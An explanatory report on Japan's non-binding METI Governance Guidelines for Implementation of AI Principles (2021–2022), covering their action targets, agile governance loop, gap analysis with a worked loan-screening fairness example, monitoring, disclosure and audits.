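# Japan's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles (2021–2022): what they ask companies to do

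## What the Guidelines are and whom they address

The Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles (the Guidelines) are non-binding guidance from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) for companies that build, operate, or supply training data for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. METI published Ver. 1.0 on 9 July 2021 and Ver. 1.1 on 28 January 2022. The AI Guidelines for Business superseded them in April 2024. METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications jointly publish that document, which they keep updating (Minoda, 2026).

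The core of the Guidelines is a list of 14 action targets, or 21 with their sub-targets, which are numbered statements of what a company should do. Target 1-1, for instance, is to understand the harm as well as the good that an AI system may do. The rest of the document illustrates the targets or explains the reasoning behind them.

### From principles to practice

The "AI principles" of the title are the seven Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (the Social Principles), which the Japanese government adopted in March 2019. One is that AI should be human-centric. The other six cover education and literacy in AI, privacy protection, security, fair competition, innovation, and, as a single principle, fairness, accountability and transparency.

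The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* derives its seven principles from three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. It addresses society at large, and above all legislatures and ministries. Companies were to write more specific goals of their own.

AI principles are hard to put into practice. The human-centric principle requires that AI not infringe fundamental human rights and that people decide for themselves how to use it. An engineer training a model to screen job applicants can agree with this and still not know which test to run, who should approve the result, or how large a difference between groups is too large. Takuya Izumi, the METI official who was lead author of the Guidelines, described the problem as a step from "what" to "how" in an October 2021 forum talk, which is reproduced in Hitachi's *AI Governance for “Trust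 from Society” in AI*.

METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), an expert group's report published the same day as Ver. 1.0 of the Guidelines, offers some evidence that companies struggled to turn AI principles into in-house rules. Members of an industry group had tried to do so and concluded that they needed a practical guide to get from one to the other. This is one group's experience, though other companies told the experts much the same.

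The experts also considered whether the missing layer should be law, and judged binding "horizontal" requirements, meaning rules for AI across all sectors, to be "unnecessary at the moment". They argued that it is hard to keep laws up to date with AI and that detailed rules can hold innovation back. They also thought that the stakes depend more on the use than on the technology. Face recognition that unlocks a phone may use the same methods as face recognition that follows a crowd through a city, but the phone's owner knows about it and can switch it off. The experts preferred to leave rule-making for cars and healthcare to those sectors, which already had long-standing safety rules.

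Industry opinion also influenced the decision. The experts drew on comments that companies and trade bodies had sent to the European Commission in 2020 about its plans for AI law. Many of these favoured soft law, and none favoured binding rules for every AI application. But many accepted in theory that high-risk applications might need regulation, provided that the Commission defined them carefully. The comments are therefore evidence against regulating all AI, but much weaker evidence against cross-sector rules for high-risk applications. The experts also pointed to a government handbook meant to improve consumers' understanding of AI, but conceded that such education works only if companies supply the information.

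They limited the judgement to the present and made an exception for "some specific areas". METI's slides *経済産業省におけるAIガバナンスに関する取組* (2022) contrast the ministry's choice with the European Union's draft law, which mixed cross-sector and sectoral rules, and with an apparent American preference for sectoral ones. Japan did pass an AI Act in 2025, but according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), it has no penalties and, in substance, only one of its 28 articles places a duty on companies.

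The title page of the Guidelines lists the same expert group and a smaller working group. The expert group's 19 members, led by Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo, included academics, lawyers, people from companies such as Microsoft Japan and Panasonic, and two representatives of consumer organisations. The working group consisted of a law professor, three practising lawyers, a manager from the electronics company NEC and a partner at the auditor PwC Aarata. METI officials served as the secretariat and interviewed about twenty companies and organisations. Business therefore had more opportunities than consumers to influence the drafting.

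### Systems, roles and layers

METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1* (2022) covers systems that use machine learning, where the software's behaviour comes at least partly from patterns in data rather than rules written by a programmer. Such a system counts as AI if it can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of objectives that people have set. This definition, which METI adapted from the OECD, includes machines that contain such software. METI also expects companies to consult the Guidelines, where necessary, for other software that could replace a human decision and whose reasoning users cannot easily see.

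The Guidelines define four roles:

- A developer builds an AI system for its own use or for others. A company that retrains a system to keep up its performance is a developer too.
- An operator runs an AI system, for itself or for others, and bears some responsibility for its operation or performance. It may have simply bought the system.
- A user only uses a system that somebody else developed or operates, and bears no such responsibility. This takes in businesses as well as consumers; METI would rather distinguish users by how well they understand AI.
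- A data provider supplies others, as a business, with data for purposes such as training AI systems.

The targets apply to developers, operators and data providers, which METI groups as "AI companies". Users have no targets. One company can hold several roles, and the line between operator and user can be hard to find because it depends on being responsible "to a certain extent". The Guidelines describe a similar difficulty for an invented company that develops systems other firms own and run. It regards itself as partly an operator because its maintenance contract gives it duties in their operation. A firm may well have to read its contracts to know which role it has.

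Only six of the 21 targets and sub-targets (3-1-3, 3-2, 3-3, 3-3-1, 3-4 and 3-4-1) concern data providers. These include describing data sets, teaching staff about AI ethics and sharing information with other companies. The other 15 concern developers and operators.

METI distinguishes a company's top management from its operations staff. Top management is responsible for the general direction and for disclosure to and cooperation with shareholders and other stakeholders. Operations staff design and run the procedures that follow from that direction, and do or support analysis, goal setting and evaluation. In a small firm, the same people may do both. The phrase "under the leadership of top management" occurs in 19 of the 21 targets, all except 3-1-3 and 4-3. One hypothetical company takes it to mean creating momentum inside the organisation and supporting the operations staff.

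### Targets, examples and a checklist

According to METI, every AI company whose systems could have "a certain level" of negative impact on society should carry out the action targets. The rest is reference material, which a company may adopt, adapt or ignore.

Most of that material is practical examples, with one to five for each target. In each, an invented company explains in the first person how it meets the target. The companies include small developers where the chief technology officer knows every project and large groups whose business units cannot agree on a policy. Several describe their own mistakes. One operator, for example, took no interest in its own readiness for AI until user complaints piled up. Short columns between the examples cover side topics such as databases of AI incidents.

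The Guidelines have three appendices. Appendix 1 lists the targets again. Appendix 2 is a checklist for gap analysis, the central procedure of target 3-1, in which a company compares an AI system with the company's goals and assesses the harm any gap could cause. According to METI's *AI原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0* (2021), a set of summary slides, the checklist has 43 items and 136 specific examples under five headings, which run from the system's context to its monitoring. One item is whether the developer and operator have considered who will use the system, and an example under it is whether users may include children or elderly people. Appendix 3 sets out the theory behind the order of the targets.

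METI made so much of this optional because companies had told the expert group they feared a checklist would become an obligation in practice, whatever its legal status. The experts also thought that firms new to AI might feel bound to deal with every item. METI therefore warns that its checklist may contain too much or too little for a given system.

### The agile governance loop

The targets follow a model that METI calls agile governance, in which organisations keep revising their goals and rules as conditions change. METI's argument for it is that software and the physical world are now so closely connected, and change so quickly, that nobody can sensibly fix goals and procedures in advance. For a company using AI, the loop has six stages:

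1. Conditions and risks analysis (targets 1-1 to 1-3). The company studies what good and harm its AI systems may do, how far society accepts them, and its own AI proficiency, which is how ready it is to develop and operate AI.
2. Goal setting (2-1). It considers whether to set AI governance goals, the aims that guide its use of AI. Many companies publish theirs as an AI policy. A company may also adopt the Social Principles as they stand.
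3. System design (3-1 to 3-4). It builds an AI management system. Despite the name this is not software but the people, rules and procedures through which the company pursues its goals.
4. Implementation (4-1 to 4-3). It puts the management system to work, monitors its AI systems, keeps records and considers what to publish.
5. Evaluation (5-1 and 5-2). People independent of the management system check whether it works, and the company considers asking outsiders for their views.
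6. Re-analysis (6-1). The company returns to the questions of the first stage.

The first stage may lead a company to reject AI altogether, limit it to uses where the possible harm is minor, or also use it where the harm could be greater and manage that harm.

After evaluation, the loop divides into two cycles. The inner cycle returns to system design to repair the management system, while the outer cycle returns to the analysis of conditions and may change the goals. Suppose a lender's goal is to treat loan applicants fairly. If its auditors find that staff skipped the fairness check on half of the new models, the goal is still sound but the procedure needs fixing, so the lender follows the inner cycle. If staff ran every check properly but customers have come to object to any refusal that no person has reviewed, the lender has to follow the outer cycle, because the management system worked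 but the goal no longer reflects what customers expect.

METI sets no interval for either cycle and asks only that companies re-analyse "in a timely manner". Companies could therefore do so too rarely or too often, and one hypothetical company is wary of "governance fatigue" from haphazard re-analysis. At the 2021 forum, Tadashi Mima of Hitachi Consulting said that Hitachi reviewed its system about every six months. METI meant the loop to apply to the Guidelines as well, calling them a "living document" and not expecting them to work for long without revision. Ver. 1.1 appeared within seven months, after a public consultation.

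### Legal effect and the duty to explain

The Guidelines are not legally binding. METI warns that a company that sets up its structures in accordance with them does not necessarily comply with the relevant laws, so it must check its legal compliance separately.

METI hoped the Guidelines would gain influence through dealings between companies. Several firms usually work on an AI system before it reaches its final users, and Izumi wanted them to have a common vocabulary, including in their contracts. It was unclear from the start whether that would be enough. The expert group itself wrote that companies might have too little incentive to use a non-binding guideline. As one possible remedy, it mentioned extra points in government procurement for companies that respect AI principles.

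In four targets METI lets a company decline, provided that it is ready to say why:

| Target | What the company may decline to do | On what basis | To whom it should be ready to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3 | Evaluate its AI proficiency | It judges the possible harm to be minor | Its stakeholders |
| 2-1 | Set AI governance goals | It judges the possible harm to be minor | Its stakeholders |
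| 4-3 | Disclose information about its AI governance | It has considered disclosure and decided against it | People outside the company |
| 5-2 | Seek opinions from outside | It has considered asking and decided against it | People outside the company |

This resembles the "comply or explain" rule of corporate governance codes, under which a listed company either follows a provision or states publicly why it does not. METI's version is weaker because the company only has to be ready to give its reasons, so outsiders who don't ask may never learn that it declined to follow a provision. One of the hypothetical companies in the Guidelines is new to AI and, for now, uses it only where there is little potential for harm. It sets no governance goals but keeps a record of the discussion in case a stakeholder asks why.

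## Analysing risks, setting goals and finding gaps

By working through Targets 1-1 to 2-1, a company arrives at an AI policy for the whole company or one of its business units. Under Target 3-1, it applies that policy to individual systems.

### Harms, acceptance and proficiency

Under Target 1-1, top managers should understand both the benefits and the harms that AI systems may bring, and keep that understanding up to date. Past incidents are a main source of this understanding. In METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2022), one hypothetical company looks for incidents involving systems similar to its own in function or field. If it finds none, it looks for specific warnings that one could happen. METI reasons that many of the harms from AI systems are unintended because the systems learn from data, and that past cases help a company reduce these harms.

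The record of incidents is incomplete, though. METI points companies to the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI released in November 2020 with more than 1,000 entries. Most of these reportedly came from initial lists supplied by academics. Companies also have unpublished near misses, which they may regard as intellectual property. Finding no incidents in a search is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

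Under target 1-2, a company finds out how far society accepts its kind of AI system, both before it offers the system in full and afterwards. It should consider potential stakeholders as well as direct ones, by which METI means any company, organisation or individual that the system could affect. One hypothetical company starts with consumer surveys from Japan and abroad and the views of citizens' groups. To make the results usable for its managers, it sorts AI applications into four kinds:

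- applications that society is very unlikely to accept, whatever the company says
- applications that society will probably accept if the company actively gives a full explanation
- applications that society will probably accept if the company explains them where necessary
- applications that are unlikely to harm consumers

The first three categories measure how much explaining the company would have to do, although it presents this as a ranking by size of harm. The two can differ because people may readily accept a system that seriously harms a few of them, particularly if nobody has noticed the harm. METI also does not place any actual application in the four categories.

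In the practical examples, companies that use AI more widely meet regularly with outside experts. One company reports the experts' views directly to its board, and believes this is why it made AI ethics training compulsory for all employees.

Under Target 1-3, a company assesses its AI proficiency by considering how much experience it has with AI systems, how many people work on them, how experienced those people are, and how well they understand AI technology and ethics. Two hypothetical companies use a readiness scale that Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, published in 2019, and consider whether their proficiency is in proportion to the effect of their AI systems on society and the range of people affected. One of them, the operator that ignored its readiness until users complained, had assumed that the scale was for developers. It adapted parts of the scale for its own use after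 finding that its staff did not know enough about AI to communicate properly with the developer of its systems.

Companies that judge the possible harm to be minor are exempt from assessing how experienced they are with AI. This is a weakness, because a company with no experience of AI is poorly placed to make that judgement.

### Whether to set goals

Under target 2-1, the company uses what it has learned to decide whether it needs AI governance goals. In one practical example, a company new to AI that keeps to low-harm uses sets no goals, but will reconsider if it expands into riskier ones. In another, the company is just as new to AI, but some of its applications could do more than minor harm. It therefore adopts the Social Principles as its goals for the time being, trains staff in them through e-learning, and studies other companies' policies because it expects to need its own.

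The experienced company publishes its own goals. It has had no serious incident, but public opinion on many of its applications is still unsettled, and it wants customers and consumers to know its position. It reports that publishing the goals has made discussions between its developers and customers easier.

A fourth company has business units too independent to agree easily on one policy. In the meantime, it respects the Social Principles, collects cases through an internal AI consultation desk, and thinks individual units might set goals first. The target mentions the importance of the process leading up to the goals, so METI evidently did not want companies to rush out a policy that their staff had never discussed.

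One commenter on Ver. 1.0 wanted companies to weigh the likelihood of harm as well as its seriousness when setting goals. METI answered that goals are a company's basic policy and that detailed risk analysis belongs under target 3-1.

### How gap analysis works

Target 3-1 is for companies to make gap analysis a fixed part of their AI management system. It has four steps:

1. The company identifies any gap between its AI governance goals and the AI system as it stands.
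2. It evaluates the effects of that gap.
3. If the gap does harm, the company judges whether the harm is acceptable, taking into account its severity, its scope and how often it occurs.
4. If the harm is unacceptable, the company rethinks how it develops or operates the system.

The company builds these steps in at appropriate stages, such as during design and development, before use, and after use begins. People who are not directly involved in developing or operating the system should take part. METI still considers it desirable for a company without its own goals to understand the Social Principles and carry out the later targets as needed.

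Under the guidelines, a gap alone is no reason to stop developing or supplying a system. METI's Ver. 1.0 already included this rule and described the analysis as a prompt for improvement. The rule is sensible, because no system fully satisfies a principle as broad as fairness, and staff who expected every gap to end their project would have good reason not to look for any. But it means that whether a system with gaps goes ahead depends almost entirely on the third step, the judgement of what is acceptable.

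METI shows how companies of different sizes might organise the work. In its example of a small firm, the chief technology officer knows every project and uses the Social Principles to draw up a list of points to check. The developers look for gaps under each point and report as early as they can. The officer then reassesses the effects at a meeting that includes people from outside development. If the harm is not reasonably acceptable, the participants look for a better way to provide the system.

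A large firm with many business units instead appoints an AI governance officer and sets up an AI Ethics Review Committee, whose members don't work on the project under review. The committee turns the firm's AI policy into lists of questions, which AI management staff test with real project teams. The firm has considered a lighter check for projects whose potential harm is clearly minor, since the people running a project probably know its effects best. But it doesn't think it has enough know-how to allow this yet, so every project must go through the committee's analysis.

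The small firm's method is quick and close to the technical detail, but the person who judges the harm is also in charge of the technology. The large firm's committee is more independent, though METI does not describe it as having the power to block a project. The committee advises the team to reconsider and asks what it decided. If the answer is unconvincing, the governance officer raises the matter with the executive responsible. METI has also said that the Guidelines do not require companies to have an ethics committee.

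Some projects need wider discussion. A small developer in the practical examples notes that better data can solve some ethical problems but may not be enough in socially sensitive areas. In those areas, the developer brings in its chief legal officer. A large company calls a meeting of its development, operating and legal departments when a project enters a sensitive field that is new to the company.

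Another hypothetical example shows why the timing of gap analysis matters. A developer builds AI systems for other companies to operate, and its contracts make the operator responsible for accidents in operation unless the developer was at fault. Near the end of one project, it noticed a risk in how the system would operate, advised the customer that the project needed a redesign, and had to bear part of the cost. It has since set up a gap analysis process, which it shares with customers and carries out early, and negotiations have become smoother. Because the example is hypothetical, it doesn't prove that early analysis saves money, but it shows why a developer would want to do it even with a favourable contract.

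### Industry processes, users and data

Three sub-targets support the analysis. Under 3-1-1, a company checks whether its industry has a standard gap analysis process and, if so, builds it into its own process. When a commenter asked what such a standard process might look like, METI named the guidelines for assessing the reliability of AI in plant safety. METI and two other ministries or agencies wrote these because general methods needed interpreting for industrial plants, and they included a recording format and completed examples. Other industries have less to draw on. The practical examples for this target mention no process specific to lending, so a lender would have to start from general material such as a checklist on profiling (the automated analysis of people's characteristics).

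Under target 3-1-2, an operator that serves users should tell them about possible gaps and what it is doing about them, and give them an easy way to contact it. How it does so depends on who they are. In METI's examples, a consumer service explains the risks in plain language, says that it uses AI unless this is obvious, and offers an alternative without AI, while a company with business customers gives a shorter, more technical account. The target fits less well when an AI system makes decisions about people who never handle it. A loan applicant is a potential stakeholder under target 1-2, but may not be a "user" in METI's sense.

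Under sub-target 3-1-3, data providers should tell developers where the data came from, the policy and criteria for collecting it, the criteria for labelling it, and any limits on its use. Developers should get their data from providers that supply this information. Otherwise, a developer that finds a gap may not be able to tell whether the data caused it.

### The checklist in Appendix 2

The checklist's 43 items are lettered within each of its five parts. Seven of the concerns, including misuse, physical harm and cybersecurity, keep the same letter under context, overall design, and operation and monitoring. Fairness is item E in all three, and it also comes up under data and under model and system:

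| Part of Appendix 2 | Items | Main checks on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 7 | Developer and operator look for past incidents and known discrimination; developer chooses a measure of fairness, where possible, and assesses what range society would accept (E) |
| Overall design | 10 | Developer makes its team more diverse, adds a warning for results outside the acceptable range, and tells the operator and users if such results may occur (E) |
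| Data | 7 | Developer works out which attributes the data must cover, checks that there is enough data on each and no great imbalance, and avoids data that could entrench discrimination (D to G) |
| Model and system | 6 | Developer measures fairness, discusses the results with the operator, and varies attributes independently to see how the output changes (C) |
| Operation and monitoring | 13 | Operator makes sure that it understands the developer's warnings (E), and regularly checks the logs and the need for retraining (J) |

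The advice in item G under data is unusually definite. A data set that accurately reflects the real world may also reproduce its discrimination, and METI suggests avoiding such data even if the result reflects reality less accurately.

Companies decide which of their systems to analyse and by what criteria. METI advises them to pick out the types of system where a gap could cause great harm.

### An invented example: loan screening

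In a hypothetical example, a lender operates an AI system, built by another company, that screens loan applications. Each year the system handles 10,000 creditworthy applicants, meaning people who would repay, with 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. It wrongly refuses 4% of those in group A and 9% of those in group B.

The lender takes its goal, fairness, from the Social Principles. Under item E of the context part, the lender and the developer look into past cases of biased lending, and the developer chooses to measure the share of creditworthy applicants in each group that the system wrongly refuses. This choice matters because a simple count would suggest that group A is worse off, with 320 wrongful refusals against 180. No measure is correct for every purpose. Fairness is hard to define in a single way, as Nakao, Kobayashi and Stumpf note in *Fairness by Design* (2022).

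The developer then measures the two rates under item C of the model and system part and finds the gap. If the system wrongly refused group B's members at group A's rate, it would turn away 80 of them a year, so the gap amounts to 100 people a year. In practice the rates would be estimates, since a lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. Items E and F of the data part help to explain the gap. The training data contains far fewer records for group B, and the developer finds that there are too few for the system to judge group B's members well.

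The next step is to assess the harm. It is fairly severe, because someone wrongly refused may lose a home or a business. It affects a group that makes up a fifth of the creditworthy applicants, and it happens about twice a week. The assessors include a member of the lender's legal department who has not worked on the system. They find the harm unacceptable, and the developer retrains the system on better data. Group B's rate falls to 5%, while group A's stays at 4%.

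| | Group A | Group B before retraining | Group B after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants a year | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 320 (4%) | 180 (9%) | 100 (5%) |
| Wrongful refusals at group A's rate | 320 | 80 | 80 |
| Gap in people a year | – | 100 | 20 |

The lender then has to decide whether a gap of 20 people a year is acceptable. It could accept the gap and record why, retrain the system again, or have a member of staff review refusals, an option in line with item H of the overall design part. Once the system is in use, items E and J of the operation part should help the lender notice if the gap widens again. However, the comparison between groups reflects only 20 of the 420 people the system still wrongly refuses each year. The other 400 fall under accuracy, which has its own item.

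### Why there is no threshold

The Guidelines give no number that would answer the lender's question. Appendix 2 mentions an "acceptable range" for fairness but leaves the company to determine it. The Guidelines also give no numerical threshold for "minor" harm, although whether a company may skip targets 1-3 and 2-1 depends on that judgement.

One commenter on Ver. 1.0 asked for cases in which a company could credibly tell outsiders that the potential harm was minor. METI replied that technology and social acceptance change quickly, and that companies have the information to respond and should judge from their own analysis. Another commenter suggested that METI consider a "threshold of negative impact" for sharing the burden of AI's uncertainty between companies, but METI did not take up the idea. It also declined to give examples of socially sensitive areas, because the guidelines cover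 all sectors and were not based on a detailed analysis of each.

There are good reasons not to set a single figure. A difference of one percentage point matters more in lending than in film recommendations, and even lending has no common standard. METI cites research by the technology company Fujitsu in which the results of AI loan screening for Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom differed depending on what counted as fair in each country. But these are weak reasons not to provide worked cases for particular uses, with a range of defensible answers. Companies can find such cases elsewhere, including the loan screening example in Fujitsu's *AI Ethics Impact Assessment*.

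Without a threshold, two lenders with identical systems and the same gap of 20 people could reach opposite decisions, and both could say they had followed target 3-1. A refused applicant from group B could ask either lender for its reasons, but the Guidelines provide no figure for judging those reasons.

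## Sharing responsibility, keeping records and evaluating

A company's own staff make the decisive judgements in a gap analysis, so the quality of the analysis depends on what they know and what other companies tell them. Targets 3-2 to 3-4-2 address staff knowledge, information from other companies and preparing for incidents. Later targets cover keeping records, disclosure and checking whether the AI management system works.

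### Training staff

Under target 3-2, companies should plan how to improve their staff's understanding of AI. Executives, managers and staff with legal or ethical duties need a general education in AI ethics, while people working on AI projects need training in the technology as well. Data providers should teach AI ethics to the employees who handle the data.

A company can use outside courses or write its own. In one of METI's practical examples, a small firm with few trainees uses outside courses, such as a four-hour online introduction for people without a science background. It measures progress against the syllabus of the G-test, a Japan Deep Learning Association exam that covers AI technology and ethics. A large company with many AI systems builds its material around cases from its own applications. Its compulsory ethics course takes about an hour and began as the last part of a course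 on technology.

The small firm bases its choice on weak evidence. A magazine article claims that about 40 hours of online study can bring learners close to expert level, and one person recalls that passing the G-test took 25 to 30 hours of study. Neither figure shows that a trainee could judge whether a harm is acceptable.

Another large company worries that staff outside its AI teams who answer external inquiries will not understand the technical details, and so will be slow to notice signs of a serious incident. For now, these staff send the AI management staff the details of inquiries as well as a summary.

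### Sharing information

Target 3-3 applies unless a single department does everything from preparing the data to operating the system. Companies should identify the operational problems they cannot solve alone and share the information needed to solve them. Preferably, they should agree in advance how much to disclose and consider non-disclosure agreements to protect trade secrets. METI added a reference to fair competition in Ver. 1.1 after a commenter pointed out that the target gave no guidance on avoiding improper conduct when sharing information.

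One hypothetical developer supplies systems whose accuracy may fall as conditions change, which could damage the customer's equipment. It asks customers to monitor the output and tells them how to recognise a decline. Because a request alone does not work with customers who know little about AI, the developer also takes time to explain why the system needs maintenance and keeps answering questions after delivery.

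Another developer's systems may give poor results in cases that the training data did not cover. The developer tells operators where not to use them, both in person and in writing, and has the operators sign a form. The signature is a useful record of the explanation, but it doesn't show that the operator understood it.

Under target 3-3-1, companies should keep up with how others share such information. One hypothetical company finds no standard way to document trained models, but it does find several attempts to create one, including model cards, which describe a model's performance. It plans to build on these rather than invent its own format. Another company compares practices with other members of an AI ethics and quality organisation. It thinks developers should tell operators about the source, amount and distribution of the data, the algorithms they chose or rejected, and the accuracy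 they achieved under particular test conditions. It also warns against giving users large amounts of detail that only experts can understand.

Under target 3-3-2, companies should routinely collect news of rules, good practice and incidents, and encourage discussion inside and outside the company. Before staff went to an outside meeting, one company used to make them explain how likely they were to learn something important. It now encourages them to go, because there are few settled answers on how to respect AI principles and other companies are still looking for them too.

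A small developer started with internal discussion because some of its staff wanted to put growth before ethics. Its legal and technical departments held joint study meetings, with a facilitator in case they used the same words differently. Engineers who had argued for growth turned out to know research papers on fairness already, and the two sides disagreed less than the company had expected.

### Dividing the burden of uncertainty

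Target 3-4 is meant to spare users trouble by preventing incidents and responding early to those that happen. Under target 3-4-1, companies that share the work on an AI system should divide the burden of dealing with its uncertainty to minimise overall harm.

The uncertainty arises because a test measures only how well a model performs on data the developer already has. Suppose a developer supplies a system that inspects factory parts from photographs. The developer can measure the error rate on its test photographs, but new lighting or a new material at the factory may later produce images unlike any in the training data. The system may still give an answer for these images, and the earlier tests don't measure how often that answer will be right.

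METI had already dealt with the legal side of this problem in its contract guidelines, first issued in June 2018. They cover contracts for using data and for developing and using AI software, according to the OECD's *Contract Guidelines on Utilizing AI and Data* (2025), an entry in its policy database. Under their model contract, the developer must do the work with a certain level of care, but does not guarantee that it will complete the work or that the trained model will reach a given performance.

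METI's main reason is that the developer cannot control unknown inputs. It adds that solving the customer's problem depends on the customer's own decisions, rules and organisation. The law firm STORIA notes that the contract guidelines also cite the technical difficulty of establishing afterwards what caused a bad result, which may depend on the training data or on the quality of the data the customer later puts in.

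A developer can still make promises about known data. STORIA explains that the parties can agree on a fixed payment if the model reaches a certain level of performance on that data. This protects the customer only if the evaluation data is similar enough to what the system will process in the workplace.

In one of its examples, METI recommends giving responsibility for preventing incidents to those who are able to reduce the harm. A commenter objected that being able to reduce a risk does not make a company responsible for it. METI replied that it meant companies realistically placed to act, whatever their technical ability. During operation this is usually the operator, even if the developer has the skill to help. METI corrected its English translation from "capable of" to "able to".

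The rule makes sense where the operator controls the inputs and can stop the system. But it may leave responsibility with a company that cannot recognise a problem without help, which makes the developer's explanations under target 3-3 more important.

In METI's examples, companies often misunderstand what they are responsible for. Some operators see AI as ordinary software and expect the developer to be fully responsible for its quality. One operator, whose contract followed METI's model, had not seriously considered what it would tell users if something went wrong, because another company had built the system. It later recognised that users would come to it first, since it served them directly, and that a poor explanation could damage its reputation. An operator has to give users some answer, whoever is legally liable. This operator now does what it can to reduce the risk and explains its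 efforts with the developer's help.

A third company planned to hand over its data and leave all the work on data quality to an outside developer. It then learned from another METI guidebook that only the company commissioning the work can control the quality of the data before delivery. In some cases, the commissioning company should also bear liability for damage from using the finished product, because it alone receives the profits. The third company is now reconsidering how to divide the work.

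Contracts cannot remove all the uncertainty. One company is considering insurance for uses that greatly benefit society but occasionally cause economic loss, so that it can compensate users quickly. It is also continuing its research on reducing the uncertainty, which matters because insurance does not make losses less likely.

In February 2025, METI published a checklist for AI contracts that companies unfamiliar with AI can use, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. By June 2026, it had published a guide to civil liability in the use of AI. The guide distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that they rely on or that replaces them. One of its cases concerns the liability of an inspection company and of the developer whose AI service it uses.

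### Preparing for incidents

Under target 3-4-2, developers and operators should consider preparing plans for an AI incident or dispute and, where appropriate, rehearsing them. A plan should help the company quickly explain the incident to users, establish the extent of the damage, clarify legal responsibility, compensate victims and prevent a recurrence.

A small company in the examples has a contact point, an officer in charge and a list of outside experts. It cannot plan for every incident, so it sorts the likely ones into broad types and writes general instructions for each. A large operator also takes legal advice in advance on who would be liable for each type of damage, such as injury or a breach of privacy. It is adding AI incidents to the events that trigger its business continuity plan, because shutting down an AI system could interrupt its business.

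Both companies rehearse their emergency plans, and the large company does so at least once a year. It considers a plan that staff cannot carry out in an emergency to be a major risk itself.

The Guidelines don't define "incident". When a commenter asked what kinds of damage would count, METI replied that the Guidelines are not binding and are meant only to draw companies' attention to possible incidents. Each company therefore has to decide which events call for its response plan. A lender, for example, might treat a data leak as an incident but a year of unfair loan refusals as ordinary error, even though the refusals could harm more people.

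### Records, monitoring and retraining

Target 4-1 is to keep enough records, including records of the gap analysis, to explain to outsiders how the AI management system is working. One large company documents its AI training, its meetings about AI and the gap analysis for every development project, and lets relevant staff who weren't involved read the records. It considers these records key to later improvement, because evaluators would have little to work from without them.

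Staff at a small developer are so expert that they easily become overconfident and assume they have met the targets without checking the details. The company therefore attaches a gap analysis checklist to each progress report, and the chief technology officer questions the staff where necessary. The company also believes that a group of specialists tends to lose touch with public opinion, so it regularly shares news from outside. The checklist may become a formality if the officer seldom asks questions, because the same staff who make the assumptions fill it in.

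Target 4-2 covers individual AI systems. The operator should monitor each system during trial and full operation, with the developer's help, and record the results so that gap analysis can continue. The English text of Ver. 1.1 gives the monitoring duty to companies that "develop and operate" AI systems, but the Japanese text of METI's Ver. 1.0 mentions only companies that operate them. The METI replies published with Ver. 1.1 quote the same Japanese wording and add that developers need not do the monitoring or pay for it. The English wording appears to be a translation error, and a developer that relied on it would overestimate its duties.

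Monitoring matters because accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the model. Suppose that the factory's inspection system judges 98% of metal parts correctly but only 80% of plastic parts, because the training data contained few plastic ones. The overall accuracy depends on the mix of parts:

| Parts inspected | Calculation | Overall accuracy | Errors per 10,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% metal, 5% plastic | 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80% | 97.1% | 290 |
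| 60% metal, 40% plastic | 0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 80% | 90.8% | 920 |

The errors more than triple even though the system is no worse at judging either material. Similarly, a system can become less fair if its actual users differ from those the developer expected.

The operator is often the first to notice when a system's performance declines. In one of METI's examples, nobody at the operator can read the system's code, so the developer sets up automatic logging of the inputs and outputs that most affect performance and teaches the operator's staff how to monitor them. In another, the operator records the output, looks for serious deterioration, checks what is happening on site and tells the developer if the system may need retraining. The two companies then meet to discuss retraining. The operator can judge when to retrain because it knows what it needs from the system, while the developer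 knows what retraining can achieve.

Retraining can make a system worse or change its behaviour in unexpected ways. The developer should therefore explain in detail how the outputs have changed. Appendix 2 also suggests checking that the new model is not significantly worse, and keeping old models so that the developer can restore one if there is a problem.

Some monitoring can be automated. METI describes a service from the Japanese company GRID that detects input data unlike the training data, and a Fujitsu technology that estimates a model's accuracy from changes in its inputs. Such tools are useful when the correct answer becomes known late or never. But METI warns against relying on them too much, and wants operators to learn a system's limits by talking to its developer.

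### Disclosing AI governance

Under target 4-3, companies should consider treating information about their AI governance as part of the non-financial information covered by Japan's Corporate Governance Code, and actively disclosing it. Unlisted companies should also consider disclosure. The English text uses the word "ranking", a misleading translation of METI's Japanese verb 位置づける, which here means to treat something as belonging to a category.

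In one example, a small unlisted developer publishes its thinking on AI and finds that this sets it apart from competitors. A listed developer publishes its AI policy and describes the organisation behind it, but decides against a strong message from top management because its AI business does not yet directly affect medium- to long-term profits. It reconsiders after an institutional investor sends it a corporate governance questionnaire that includes a question about AI ethics.

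METI has some evidence that investors are interested in AI governance. Companies it interviewed reported inquiries from European institutional investors, and the investor adviser Hermes EOS had told the board of Google's parent company that investors wanted leadership on responsible AI. But METI does not say how many inquiries there were, and Hermes was addressing one of the world's largest AI companies, so this is weak evidence that investors would put pressure on an ordinary Japanese firm. The listed developer's first decision also shows a limit of investor-led disclosure, since a system may greatly affect people even if it matters little to profits.

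### Audits and outside opinions

Under target 5-1, people independent of the AI management system's design and operation should check whether it serves the company's AI governance goals. When a commenter asked who counts as independent, METI answered that it meant people with a third-party perspective who are not directly involved in the design or operation. They can be employees. The hypothetical companies choose three different arrangements:

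| Arrangement | Reason for choosing it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit department | It already audits other company rules and can share good practice between departments | It concentrates on high-risk areas, so problems elsewhere may go unnoticed |
| Self-audit within the development department | The company is small and has no audit department | Colleagues tend to judge one another leniently |
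| External audit | The auditors bring expertise and experience from other companies | The company may become passive, and the auditors may not know its particular problems |

The company with an internal audit department chooses to audit areas where society expects a lot or where there have been many incidents. It finds that departments cooperate more readily when they know why it chose them. Focusing on these areas is a reasonable use of limited time, but it depends on whether the earlier risk analysis identified the right ones.

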